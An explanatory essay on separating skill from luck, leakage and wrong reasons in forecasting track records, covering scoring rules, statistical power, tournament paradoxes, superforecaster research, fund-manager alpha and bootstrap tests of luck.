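# Telling skill from luck and wrong reasons in forecasting track records

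## What a good forecasting score can and cannot show

A forecasting track record is a forecaster's past forecasts and their outcomes. Investors use these records to choose fund managers, weather services use them to check their own predictions, and researchers now compile them for AI systems. People nearly always use them to judge from past success how far to rely on the forecaster's next answer. That inference can fail because good judgment is only one of the things that produce a good record.

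An old stock-market fraud shows how someone who knows nothing about shares can produce a perfect forecasting record. A swindler picks a share and writes to 1,024 people, telling half that it will rise over the next month and half that it will fall. At the end of the month he drops everyone who got the wrong prediction, then divides the remaining 512 in half and does the same again. After ten rounds one person remains, who has seen ten correct predictions in a row. She calculates that a guesser would manage this once in 1,024 attempts and concludes that he is not guessing. Her calculation would be right if he had written only to her, but she cannot see the letters he sent to the other 1,023 people.

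The trick works at any scale. In The Economist's *False hope* (2015), the promoter sends 100,000 emails and ends up with about 98 convinced customers. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) suggests demanding a run of correct calls so long that faking it would cost more than it earns. Each extra call doubles the number of letters needed at the start, so a run of twenty needs more than a million. The paper adds that a run too long for a complete fraud to fake may still be within reach of a mediocre manager who uses the same scheme to look better than he is.

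### Scoring a forecast

A forecast here is a probability that someone gives in advance for a question with a definite answer, such as a 70% chance of rain in York tomorrow. The question is resolved once the answer is known. Judging forecasts also requires a baseline, a simple forecast that the forecaster must beat. The baseline might be the historical frequency of rain, or the price on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens and the price serves as a probability.

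The most common score is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, with an outcome coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on Monday and 30% on Tuesday, and it rains only on Monday. Her squared error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for Monday and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 for Tuesday, so her Brier score is 0.065. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

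The Brier score, where lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes that rain has probability p and announces q, she expects to score p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term reflects how uncertain the weather is, and she cannot change it. The second term is zero only if she announces q = p. It is also small. An error of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected score, while even a perfect forecaster expects to score 0.25 on a toss-up. Differences in ability therefore produce small differences in score.

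When a question has three or more possible answers, the Brier score can rank a forecaster below a rival who gave the actual result a lower probability. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, illustrates this with an imaginary football match between Brazil and Ghana. One person gives 50% to a Brazilian win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a defeat, while a rival gives 55%, 45% and 0%. Brazil wins. The usual Brier score for several outcomes is half the sum of the squared differences, where lower is better, and the rival does slightly worse (0.20 against 0.19) despite having given a Brazilian win a higher probability. The log score avoids this because it is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Higher is better, and the rival scores −0.60 against −0.69. However, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity. MacKay, a mathematician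 who runs football prediction tournaments in his department at the University of York, switched to log scores after 2014 and saw players put everything on one result near the end and finish with minus infinity.

Those players were acting rationally. A prize for coming first removes the incentive for honesty that a proper score creates, because someone in third place with two matches left gains more from a bold forecast than from a candid one. As MacKay points out, a weather forecaster's bonus has to be proportional to the score. A bonus that starts at some threshold brings back the incentive to gamble.

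### Calibration and discrimination

A single average score also combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often events happen, so events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. For example, three hypothetical forecasters could predict rain in a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100.

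| Forecaster | Forecasts over 100 days | Calibration penalty | Discrimination credit | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alma | 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Bruno | 60% on 40 days (24 wet), 10% on 60 days (6 wet) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Cleo | 60% on all 30 wet days, 40% on all 70 dry days | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The Brier score equals the town's built-in uncertainty, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, minus the discrimination credit, plus the calibration penalty. The credit measures how far the frequency of rain within each group of forecasts departs from 30%, and the penalty measures how far each stated probability lies from the frequency in its group. (MacKay, following the usage of meteorologists, calls the two terms resolution and reliability.)

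Alma is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because she knows the climate and nothing about tomorrow. Cleo tells every wet day from every dry one but still scores worse than Bruno, because she gives only a 60% chance of rain on the wet days and 40% on the dry ones. Anyone who noticed this could read her 60% as certain rain and her 40% as certain sunshine, and would then have a perfect score. Given enough past forecasts, other people can often correct poor calibration in this way, but they can't correct missing discrimination like Alma's, because the forecasts never contained the information.

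Alma's 0.21 is also the natural baseline for the town, and a score means little without one. In a drier place with rain one day in ten, a constant forecast of 10% already scores 0.09. A forecaster who scores 0.10 there has a better score than Bruno's 0.15 but does worse than the constant forecast. Because forecasts can be more accurate simply when the weather is easier to forecast, the verification guide hosted by CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, distinguishes accuracy, or closeness to the truth, from skill, which is accuracy relative to an unskilled reference forecast. A common measure of skill divides a forecaster's improvement on the baseline by the baseline, which gives Bruno (0.21 − 0.15) / 0.21, or about 29%. This rescaling helps, but it does not make different sets of questions equivalent, and MacKay concludes that scores from tournaments with different events cannot be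 compared fairly.

### Where a good score comes from

A forecaster can beat a sensible baseline without being skilled. There are at least five other explanations, and MacKay's first tournament, on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup, illustrates two of them, luck and copying. MacKay won by 0.002. By his rule of thumb, a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 before we can be nearly certain that the winner is also the best forecaster, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky. His head of department came second by taking all his probabilities from bookmakers' odds.

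Language models can copy a prediction market's forecasts without anyone intending it. Many of the questions used to test them come from prediction-market websites, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the market's forecasts may therefore be in a model's training data or search results. If so, comparing the model with the market is circular.

Leakage is a more direct problem, in which information about the outcome reaches a forecaster who should not have it. It usually happens in a backtest, an evaluation on questions whose outcomes were already known when it began. An AI system asked to predict last year's election may have read who won. Inside knowledge can make a record misleading even when the test is sound. An official who forecasts her own ministry's decisions will beat most outsiders without cheating, but her record does not show how well she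 would forecast the wheat harvest. Shortcuts are cues that go with the right answer in the test data but are not what the task is about. If the people who write the questions like dramatic events, most of which never happen, a forecaster who has learned to give low probabilities to anything that sounds dramatic will do well on their questions but lose that advantage when someone else writes them.

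Luck does not carry over from one forecast to the next. The swindler's eleventh letter has an even chance of being wrong, however the first ten turned out. But copying, leakage, inside knowledge and shortcuts can keep producing good scores for years, until something changes, such as the bookmaker no longer quoting odds, the test moving to questions that are still open, or the official taking another job.

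A longer record helps to rule out luck, because good and bad luck tend to cancel over many questions, although this takes more questions than most people expect. More questions of the same sort don't help to detect copying. If the head of department copied the bookmakers' odds for ten thousand matches, his score would be a very precise estimate of how good the bookmakers are. A longer record would expose him only if it happened to include forecasts made after the odds disappeared. A good record can also have more than one cause. Bailey and colleagues suspect that trading strategies that beat the market by a wide margin in backtests typically combine some valid insight with some fitting to accidents of the past data.

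Skill can be defined as the tendency to beat a stated baseline on fresh questions of a stated kind. It has to be a tendency because a single good run may be luck, and the questions have to be fresh so that their answers haven't already leaked. A well-chosen baseline also keeps copied forecasts from counting as skill. The head of department has plenty of skill against a forecast of one third for each result, but none against the bookmakers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* accordingly proposes that ambitious tests measure how much a system outperforms the human crowd.

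The words "of a stated kind" matter most. The official is skilled at forecasting her ministry while she works there, but it would be a mistake to read this as skill at forecasting politics. A forecaster is right for the wrong reasons when the success comes from luck, or from a cue or source that will stop working when conditions change. But every method depends on some conditions, so whether a cue counts as a wrong reason depends on which changes one has in mind. Election forecasts built on polls, for example, would fail if people stopped answering pollsters, yet few would call polls a shortcut for that reason.

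### Accidentally true beliefs

Philosophers have faced the same difficulty in defining knowledge. Most agree that a true belief is not enough, since people can arrive at one by accident. Bertrand Russell gives the example of someone who looks at a stopped clock, thinking it is running, just when it happens to show the right time. That person has a true belief about the time but does not know what time it is.

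Even a well-supported belief can be true only by luck, as Edmund Gettier showed in 1963. In one of his cases, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones has in fact sold the car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith's belief is true. An analyst who predicts that a government will fall over its budget, and then sees it fall over a bribery scandal, is in much the same position. Being wrong about the cause does not worsen the analyst's Brier score.

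A belief can be true by luck because of the surroundings in which it was formed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* describes Alvin Goldman's case of Henry, who drives through a county full of barn façades that look real from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn and correctly believes it is a barn. His eyesight is fine, but the same glance at almost any other point on the road would have misled him. Duncan Pritchard bases an account of luck on this feature. He counts a true belief as lucky if it would be false in most nearby possible situations where the person forms it in the same way. On that account, whether Henry was lucky depends on what would have happened elsewhere on the road, so we may not be able to tell from a record of what did happen.

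Reliabilism, which Goldman set out in 1979, is the philosophical theory closest to judging by track record. It holds that a belief is justified if the process behind it reliably produces true beliefs. Beddor (2026) explains in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* that "reliably" is most commonly read as producing a high ratio of true to false beliefs "in some relevant domain of situations". Reliabilists disagree about which domain is relevant. Some choose situations close to the believer's own, while others choose situations in which conditions are normal for the process.

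It is also hard to say what the process is. Conee and Feldman argue in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that any single belief comes from a process that fits many descriptions. A man who sees a maple tree from his window is using vision, and more specifically vision of a tree on a sunny afternoon, and each description has its own success rate. Similarly, one prediction may be an economic forecast, an inflation forecast and an inflation forecast in a calm year, and the forecaster may be good at one of these and poor at another. The success rate also depends on which years are counted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) reports Matthew Frise's example of weather forecasting, which is more reliable now than it was twenty years ago.

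Goldman replies that people judge reliability all the time without settling such questions. If Geraldine sinks more than 80% of her shots at the local gym, a friend who watches her can reasonably conclude that her technique is reliable, even if he cannot describe it. That seems right, but if she always shoots unguarded, her 80% is no evidence of how she would do with a defender in front of her.

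## How many forecasts it takes, and why the winner is often not the best

Luck is the only undeserved source of a good score that a longer record removes. If two forecasters answer the same questions, we can use a few lines of algebra to calculate how long the record has to be.

### Comparing two forecasters

Suppose Dora knows the true probability p of every event, while Emil is always off by d, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. On a question where he announces p + d, his squared error exceeds hers by

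(p + d − X)² − (p − X)² = d² + 2d(p − X),

where X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. On average X equals p, so the last term averages zero and Dora expects to gain d² per question. The last term is luck. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely something varies, is 2d√(p(1 − p)).

On toss-ups, where p = 0.5, that standard deviation equals d. If Emil is ten percentage points off, Dora's expected advantage is 0.01 per question and the standard deviation is 0.1, ten times as large. Averaging over n independent questions doesn't change her expected advantage, but it divides the standard deviation by √n. Her expected lead is then d√n standard deviations, a number statisticians call the z-value.

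By convention, a lead is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard deviations, because two equally good forecasters would end up that far apart only one time in twenty. Dora's actual lead will vary around her expected lead, so to have an 80% chance of passing the test (80% power), she needs an expected lead of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations. Setting d√n = 2.8 gives n = 7.84/d². She needs about 784 questions if Emil is ten points off and about 3,100 if he is five points off. Events that are easier to predict involve less luck, so at p = 0.9 it takes only about 280 questions to detect a ten-point error.

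Real forecasters all make errors, which makes them harder to tell apart. If one is off by ten percentage points and another by fifteen, and their errors are unrelated, the same calculation for toss-ups puts the number of questions needed at about 1,600. This also applies when one of the two is an AI system.

MacKay uses the same reasoning and gets figures that sound more comforting, because they count any lead, however small. Over 100 questions, a forecaster who is ten points off has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance is 2%. Dora leads 84% of the time over 100 toss-ups, but her lead is significant only about 17% of the time.

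MacKay's rule of thumb, that a winner needs a margin of about 0.02, also comes from this calculation. When two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1, the gap between their average scores over 100 questions has a standard deviation from luck of at most 0.01, so 0.02 is at least two standard deviations. The rule protects well against mistaking luck for skill, but Dora expects to beat Emil by only 0.01, so she will usually fail to reach the margin even though she knows every true probability. In his own World Cup tournament, MacKay could confidently place the leading players only to within three to five ranks either way.

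Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, published a simulation with similar results. It used the log score to compare a perfect forecaster with rivals whose forecasts contained different amounts of random error, and repeated the contest a thousand times. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in ability, the perfect forecaster's lead was significant less than half the time. In contests of 50 questions, a rival whose forecasts were off by 6.5 points on average beat the perfect forecaster about 24% of the time, almost the same figure as the algebra above gives. The worst rival, with twice as much random error, won about 8% of these contests.

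### When questions are linked

These numbers assume that the questions are independent, and often they are not. Who will win Pennsylvania and who will win Michigan are separate questions, but a polling error that spoils one forecast will probably spoil the other. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, work out what this does to a track record. Suppose a forecaster predicts N states in each of T elections, and her successes in any two states in the same election have correlation ρ. The variance of her measured accuracy, which is its standard deviation squared, is

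σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T,

where σ² is the variance for a single state. Adding states shrinks the first term, but only more elections can shrink the second. With a correlation of 0.3, for example, the fifty states and the District of Columbia are worth about three independent observations per election. Forecasting every county in the country instead would not raise that above 3.3, and it would probably lower it, since neighbouring counties tend to swing together.

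Grimmer and his co-authors then calculate how long a forecaster would need to reliably beat a coin toss. The forecasting website FiveThirtyEight had called three of the previous four presidential elections correctly. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of calling more winners than someone who tosses a coin. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time needs 2,236 years.

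Scoring probabilities state by state helps less than one might hope. In a simulation that treats FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth, it takes 84 years of elections to distinguish that model from The Economist's forecast using state Brier scores. It takes about 1,200 years using the squared error of the predicted electoral votes, which decide the presidency. A forecaster can do better on the average state and still do worse on the national result, because a few large, close states matter far more than the rest. These figures are optimistic because politics never changes in the simulation.

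The longest waits, however, come from comparisons where choosing the worse forecaster would matter little. If one side's true chance of winning is always 89%, a forecaster who says so needs 2,588 years to be reasonably sure of a better record than a rival who says 85%. (The formula for Dora and Emil gives a similar answer, about 660 elections.) But relying on that rival would add only 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, which hardly anyone would notice. Against someone who always says 50%, the forecaster needs only 28 years. Berry (2024), in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia*, replies that several statistical methods can evaluate forecasts in a reasonable time, and that forecasts which have survived many elections are probably informative. The two papers may conflict less than their titles suggest, because it takes far fewer elections to show that a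 forecast is better than a guess than to show that it is better than a competent rival.

Grimmer and colleagues doubt that judging forecasters on sports or congressional races would make up for the shortage of presidential elections. A model that predicts sports or congressional races well may not predict presidential elections well.

### Picking the winner from a crowd

The two forecasters compared so far were chosen before anyone saw their scores. A tournament may have hundreds of entrants, and most of the attention goes to whoever finishes first. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) shows that this person may not be among the best forecasters, whereas the winner of a football league is usually one of the strongest teams.

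Aldous's simulated tournament has 100 questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 5% to 95%. Each contestant has a fixed size of error and misses the true probability by that amount on every question, too high or too low at random. In a contest between two people, one who is five points more accurate wins about three times in four. But when Aldous entered 300 contestants, with errors ranging evenly from zero to thirty points, the most accurate contestants never won. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, with an error of about ten points.

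The best contestants all give nearly the true probabilities, so they get nearly the same score. Contestants who are ten points off err in different directions, and with so many of them, a few will happen to err mostly toward what occurred. Aldous illustrates this with 100 toss-ups, adding up the squared errors instead of averaging them. A perfect forecaster always scores exactly 25. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random scores 26 on average, give or take about 1, and has roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. In a field of 300, the winning score will be around 23.

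Sport is different because mistakes in sport usually hurt performance. A footballer who misjudges a shot rarely benefits from it, whereas a forecaster who says 60% when the true probability is 50% gains from the error almost as often as she loses.

The paradox weakens as the best contestants get worse. When Aldous raised everyone's error by five points or more, accurate contestants became the most likely winners again, though the very best still won less often than one might expect. He also warns that his contestants' errors are independent, while real contestants read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. An error of ten points worsens a score by only 0.01 per question, so a client who hired the winner would still get forecasts nearly as good as the best available. But the client would be wrong to treat the winning score as an accurate measure of the winner's skill.

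A reader can correct for this by shrinking the winner's lead. Suppose the average Brier score in a tournament is 0.20. Suppose also that the contestants' true abilities vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.02 and that luck adds a further spread of 0.02. Someone scores 0.14, a lead of 0.06 over the average. The best estimate of how much of the lead is skill is

variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of luck) = 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.0004) = ½.

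Half the lead should last, so the forecaster should be expected to score about 0.17 next time. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. With four times as many questions, the spread due to luck would halve and 80% of the lead should last. The same fraction is also the correlation one would expect between the contestants' scores in two tournaments of equal length, so a tournament's organisers can estimate it by running a second one. (It says how much to discount each lead. How many of those at the top have no skill at all, the false discovery rate, is a separate calculation.)

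### Bold calls and the prizes that encourage them

The shrinkage formula assumes that luck affects all forecasters equally, but in Aldous's tournament it affects the worse forecasters more because their forecasts are further from the truth. When this difference is large enough, a spectacular success can be a sign of poor judgment.

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue this in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), using a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts that professionals gave The Wall Street Journal. To see why, suppose markets crash in 5 quarters out of 100. An excitable analyst predicts a crash in 40 quarters, picked roughly at random, and gets two of the five crashes right. A careful analyst predicts a crash only twice and is right once. The excitable analyst has twice as many famous successes, but he was wrong in 41 quarters, compared with 5 for the careful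 one.

The Wall Street Journal data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, according to Warwick Business School's *those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. In an interview in Marotta On Money's *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2020), one of the researchers says the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts had by far the worst record overall. The interview also mentions Sung Won Sohn, who credited one success to a visit to a Californian jeans producer that could not keep up with demand at $250 a pair. Sohn concluded that people must have money to spend. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* attributes such calls to forecasters overreacting to signals.

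None of this would mislead anyone who scored all of an analyst's forecasts, including the forgotten false alarms. But people usually hear about an analyst because of the one bold call that came true.

As in MacKay's tournaments, competing for first place can lead even good forecasters to make bold forecasts, because a surprising forecast that comes true puts its author ahead of everyone else. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a perfect forecaster in a tournament with five questions and thirty rivals. When she answered honestly, she finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much better than the 9.7% expected by chance. Distorting two of her five answers raised that rate to 17.3%. The incentive to distort a single answer falls sharply once a tournament has about ten questions.

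More questions do not help if they all depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a forecaster who must answer questions in 2023 about US politics in 2025 and thinks the presidential election is a toss-up. The forecaster could pick a winner and answer every other question as if that candidate had already won. Half the time this produces an excellent score. If every answer depended entirely on the election, the average Brier score from this strategy would be 0.5, twice as bad as the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. But if several forecasters on a leaderboard gambled this way, one of them would very probably come first.

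Some forecasting websites have unintentionally rewarded exaggeration. Sempere and Lawsen found that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, multiplied each Brier score by the share of the time a question was open during which the forecaster had been active. If the event happened early, the question closed early, so a few days of activity could count as the full period. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise will not happen and the question stays open for a year. A forecaster would get the best expected score by entering 74% for the first two weeks.

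Leaderboards that add up points over many questions have a different weakness, because they reward answering more questions. Lawsen, a highly ranked Metaculus user, judged that someone who copied the site's median forecast on every question could reach the top 100 within a few months. At least one of the top ten users had done worse per question than the crowd's forecast.

### What lasted among human forecasters

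The best evidence on lasting skill comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. IARPA chose the questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues analysed 743 people who took part for two years and answered an average of 121 questions each. They adjusted the scores for question difficulty, since participants could choose which questions to answer. Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of consistency, was 0.88. It would have been close to zero if luck had decided the scores, because a person's results on some questions would not have predicted their results on the rest.

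After the first 25 questions had closed, of which participants had attempted about 15 on average, Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart on the remaining questions, over two years. Dora needs hundreds of questions to prove she is better than Emil, but individual luck largely cancels in a group of a hundred people. Fifteen questions can therefore be enough to show that the top group is better on average, even if many of its members were merely lucky.

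In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) split the questions answered by each of 515 forecasters into two random halves and found a correlation of 0.74 between accuracy on one half and accuracy on the other. The correlation between leaderboard ranks from one season to the next was much lower, at 0.37 in one pair of seasons and 0.44 in the next. They conclude that assessments of skill become less reliable with time. The random halves may also share some luck, because related questions can end up in different halves. The lower figures are the relevant ones for choosing whom to rely on next year, and they suggest that a little under half of a forecaster's lead lasts. For participants who traded on prediction markets instead of stating probabilities, the correlations between seasonal earnings ranks were only 0.25 and 0.18.

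The project gave the name superforecasters to the top 2% of each season. If results follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.4 between seasons, only about 12% of one season's top 2% would be in the top 2% again the next. That is six times what chance would give, but most would still drop out. The actual superforecasters did much better than this, at least as a group. Aldous quotes a report by the project's researchers that they kept up their high accuracy for two years, "defying expectations of regression toward the mean". However, the researchers had also put them into elite teams as soon as they were selected, and forecasters in ordinary teams were already more accurate than those who worked alone. Some of their lasting accuracy may therefore have come from the teams and not from the individuals.

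Part of the skill also seems to be diligence. Participants could revise their forecasts until a question closed, and rankings based on their last forecasts were more consistent (a correlation of 0.83 between the two halves) than rankings based on their first ones (0.68). Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest this is because some people reliably put more effort into updating.

A tournament organiser may not be able to wait for a hundred questions to resolve, so the researchers also looked for earlier signs of talent. In the table, a higher number means a closer link with accuracy. When a sign came from the forecasts themselves, the researchers measured it on one half of a person's questions and measured accuracy on the other half.

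| Sign | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 |
| First forecasts close to the crowd's average | 0.52 |
| Small revisions | 0.45 |
| Frequent revisions | 0.32 |
| Score on reasoning tests | 0.27 |
| Confident first forecasts | 0.15 |
| Score on political knowledge tests | 0.10 |
| Self-reported open-mindedness | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | 0 |
| Own rating of expertise | 0 |

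People's behavior predicted their accuracy much better than their descriptions of themselves did. In earlier research on political experts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. Among the tournament's volunteers, this distinction predicted almost nothing. Reasoning tests may also become less predictive as forecasters gain practice. Mellers and colleagues found that the correlation between accuracy and one such test fell from 0.22 on the first fifty questions to 0.10 on the last fifty.

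All of this concerns questions about politics and economics, and skill carries over only partly to other subjects. In Tetlock's study, experts' calibration within their specialty correlated at 0.39 with their calibration outside it.

Closeness to the crowd is the best early sign in the table, but it is also the easiest to fake, because a forecaster who can see the crowd's average can copy it and get a perfect score. This sign worked because the participants in this analysis forecast independently and the crowd's average was more accurate than most of them. Forecasters who knew something the crowd did not would score poorly by this measure, at least until the questions resolved.

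## How luck is separated from skill among fund managers

Researchers have decades of monthly results for thousands of mutual funds, a record that forecasting tournaments lack. Economists have used these results since the 1960s to ask how many managers are skilled. A fund can earn a high return just by taking more risk, so the baseline for judging skill has to account for risk.

### Alpha

Alpha is the part of a fund's return that its exposure to known market risks does not explain. Researchers estimate it with a regression, which finds the mixture of risks that best matches the fund's ups and downs. A common version, which Mark Carhart proposed in 1997, is

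r = α + b(market) + s(size) + h(value) + m(momentum) + ε,

where r is the fund's return in a given month above the interest on Treasury bills. The market factor is the stock market's own return above Treasury bills. The other three are the extra returns of small companies over large ones, of cheap shares over expensive ones, and of recent winners over recent losers. The numbers b, s, h and m measure how strongly the fund moves with each factor, and ε is whatever is left over that month. A manager gets no credit for the factor returns, because anyone could have earned them by buying the same kinds of shares without picking among them.

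The t-statistic is the estimated alpha divided by its standard error, which measures how far luck typically throws the estimate off. It is used in the same way as the z-value in the comparison of Dora and Emil. Suppose a manager's true alpha is 2% a year and her leftover returns have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points a year. After T years her expected t-statistic is about 2√T/7, which is only about 1 after twelve and a half years. She needs 96 years to have an 80% chance of passing a test at the 5% level.

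Leaving a factor out of the regression can make a rewarded risk look like skill. If a manager buys small companies at random during a period when they return 3% a year more than large ones, a regression that includes only the market will show an alpha of about 3%. Adding the size factor removes it. In general, a missing factor that is unrelated to the others adds its average return, multiplied by the fund's exposure, to the fund's alpha. As with copied odds, a longer record makes the mistake more convincing, because the t-statistic keeps rising.

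### Selling insurance against a crash

Some risks don't show up in a track record until they cause a loss. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) gives the example of an imaginary manager, Oz, who starts a hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment fund) with $100 million. He sells contracts that each pay $1 million if an event with a 10% chance, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market, happens by the end of the year. He sells 111 of them at the fair price of $100,000 each, collects about $11 million, and puts all the fund's money in Treasury bills at 4%, so he can always pay what he owes.

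Nine times out of ten the event does not happen, and the fund ends the year with $115.5 million, a return of 15.5%. If it does happen, Oz pays out $111 million and his investors are left with about $4.5 million. The probability-weighted average is about $104 million, which is what Treasury bills alone would have produced. Still, the fund has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of going five years without a crash.

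If Oz reports once a year, he reports a 15.5% return every year until the crash. A regression on those figures would give an alpha of 11.5% with no variation, and so an infinite t-statistic. The standard error is calculated from the bad luck a fund has had so far, and Oz's fund has had none. He charges 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above 4%, and expects to earn more than $19 million over five years, including the cases where the fund crashes.

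Foster and Young prove that this works for any target. A manager without skill can place a fair bet that multiplies the fund by 1.1 with probability 1/1.1 and otherwise loses everything. If he makes this bet once a year for ten years, he has a 39% chance (1/1.1¹⁰) of beating the benchmark by 10% every year, even if he doesn't know how a skilled manager would earn such returns.

Real funds are unlikely to be this crude. Foster and Young cite a more realistic version from the economist Andrew Lo, in which the manager sells options that pay out if the S&P 500 index falls by more than about 7% within one to three months. They cite research showing that many hedge funds that invest in shares have returns resembling those from selling such options, though this does not prove the managers intended it. As they point out in *Hedge Fund Wizards* (2007), a manager can always argue that he disagreed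 with the market about the odds, and he may believe it.

Adding a factor for option-selling to the regression would catch the forms of option-selling that researchers have thought of. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010) concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone. Postponing bonuses or taking them back after losses does not solve the problem unless investors can also see what the manager holds.

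### Testing a thousand managers at once

Even if nobody is selling crash insurance and the regression includes every relevant risk, testing many managers produces many false successes through luck alone. Suppose 30 of 1,000 managers (3%) are skilled. If the test has 80% power, 24 of them pass. If it also has a 5% false-positive rate, about 49 of the 970 unskilled managers pass too. Only 24 of the 73 who pass are skilled, so the false discovery rate, the expected share of passing managers who are unskilled, is about two-thirds.

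An unskilled manager has a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level. An investor may misread this as a 95% chance that a manager who passes is skilled. The chance is lower than that because there are 32 times as many unskilled managers as skilled ones.

A stricter test passes fewer managers who were merely lucky, but it also rejects more of the skilled ones. The table shows what happens to the same 1,000 managers as the threshold rises.

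| False-positive rate | Skilled managers who pass | Unskilled managers who pass | Share of passes that are skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 49 | 33% |
| 1% | 17 | 10 | 64% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1 | 89% |

Assuming 80% power is also generous. The manager with a 2% alpha and a 12.5-year record has less than a 30% chance of passing even the 5% test. If all 30 skilled managers were like her, fewer than one in six of those who passed would be skilled.

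### Simulating a world without skill

One way to allow for all these tests is to work out how good the best funds would look if no manager had skill. Textbook formulas are unreliable for this because funds take very different risks and their returns do not follow a bell curve. *Can Mutual Fund “Stars” Really Pick Stocks?* (Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues, 2006) instead uses a bootstrap, a simulation that reshuffles real data. The basic procedure has five steps.

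1. Run the regression for each fund and subtract the estimated alpha from the fund's returns. Every fund now has an alpha of exactly zero but keeps its own risks and its own erratic months.
2. Draw months at random from the record, allowing repeats, to make up a new history.
3. Run the regressions again on the new history. Some funds will show a positive alpha, which must be luck because the first step removed any skill.
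4. Note the t-statistic of a fund near the top, such as the one that beats 99% of the others.
5. Repeat the last three steps a thousand times or more, and count how often the simulated figure is at least as high as the real one.

If the best simulated funds match the best real funds in fewer than 5% of the simulations, luck alone is unlikely to explain the real funds' results. The best of many funds needs a higher t-statistic than a single fund would to suggest skill. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Harvey and Liu (2022) simulated 186 funds with no skill and found that the best one had a t-statistic of 2.78 on average, compared with the usual cutoff of 1.96 for a single fund.

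The economist John Cochrane explains in his teaching notes that if real t-statistics are more spread out than the simulated ones, differences in skill must account for the extra spread. A wider spread shows that some managers are skilled (or unusually bad), but not which ones. The bootstrap only reshuffles past months, so if Oz's fund has not crashed yet, none of the simulations will include a crash, and the bootstrap will miss that risk just as the t-statistic does.

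Two bootstrap studies of American funds reached opposite conclusions from similar data. Kosowski and colleagues, using returns from 1975 to 2002, found that a sizable minority of managers picked shares well enough to more than cover their costs. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross‐Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found that few did. They saw evidence of superior and inferior managers at the extremes only after adding expenses back to the funds' returns.

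Harvey and Liu traced the disagreement to how each team drew its months. Kosowski and colleagues included only funds with at least 60 months of returns, and reshuffled each fund's leftover returns separately. Real funds often hold the same shares and get lucky together. Separate reshuffling breaks that link, as well as the link between a fund's leftover returns and what the market did in the same month. When Harvey and Liu tried the method on simulated funds with no skill, a test that should have given false positives 5% of the time gave them 8.5% to 23.2% of the time, depending on how near the top they looked. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) compared the two methods on British funds and also found that the Kosowski method produces narrow confidence intervals, which make a fund's actual result look more exceptional.

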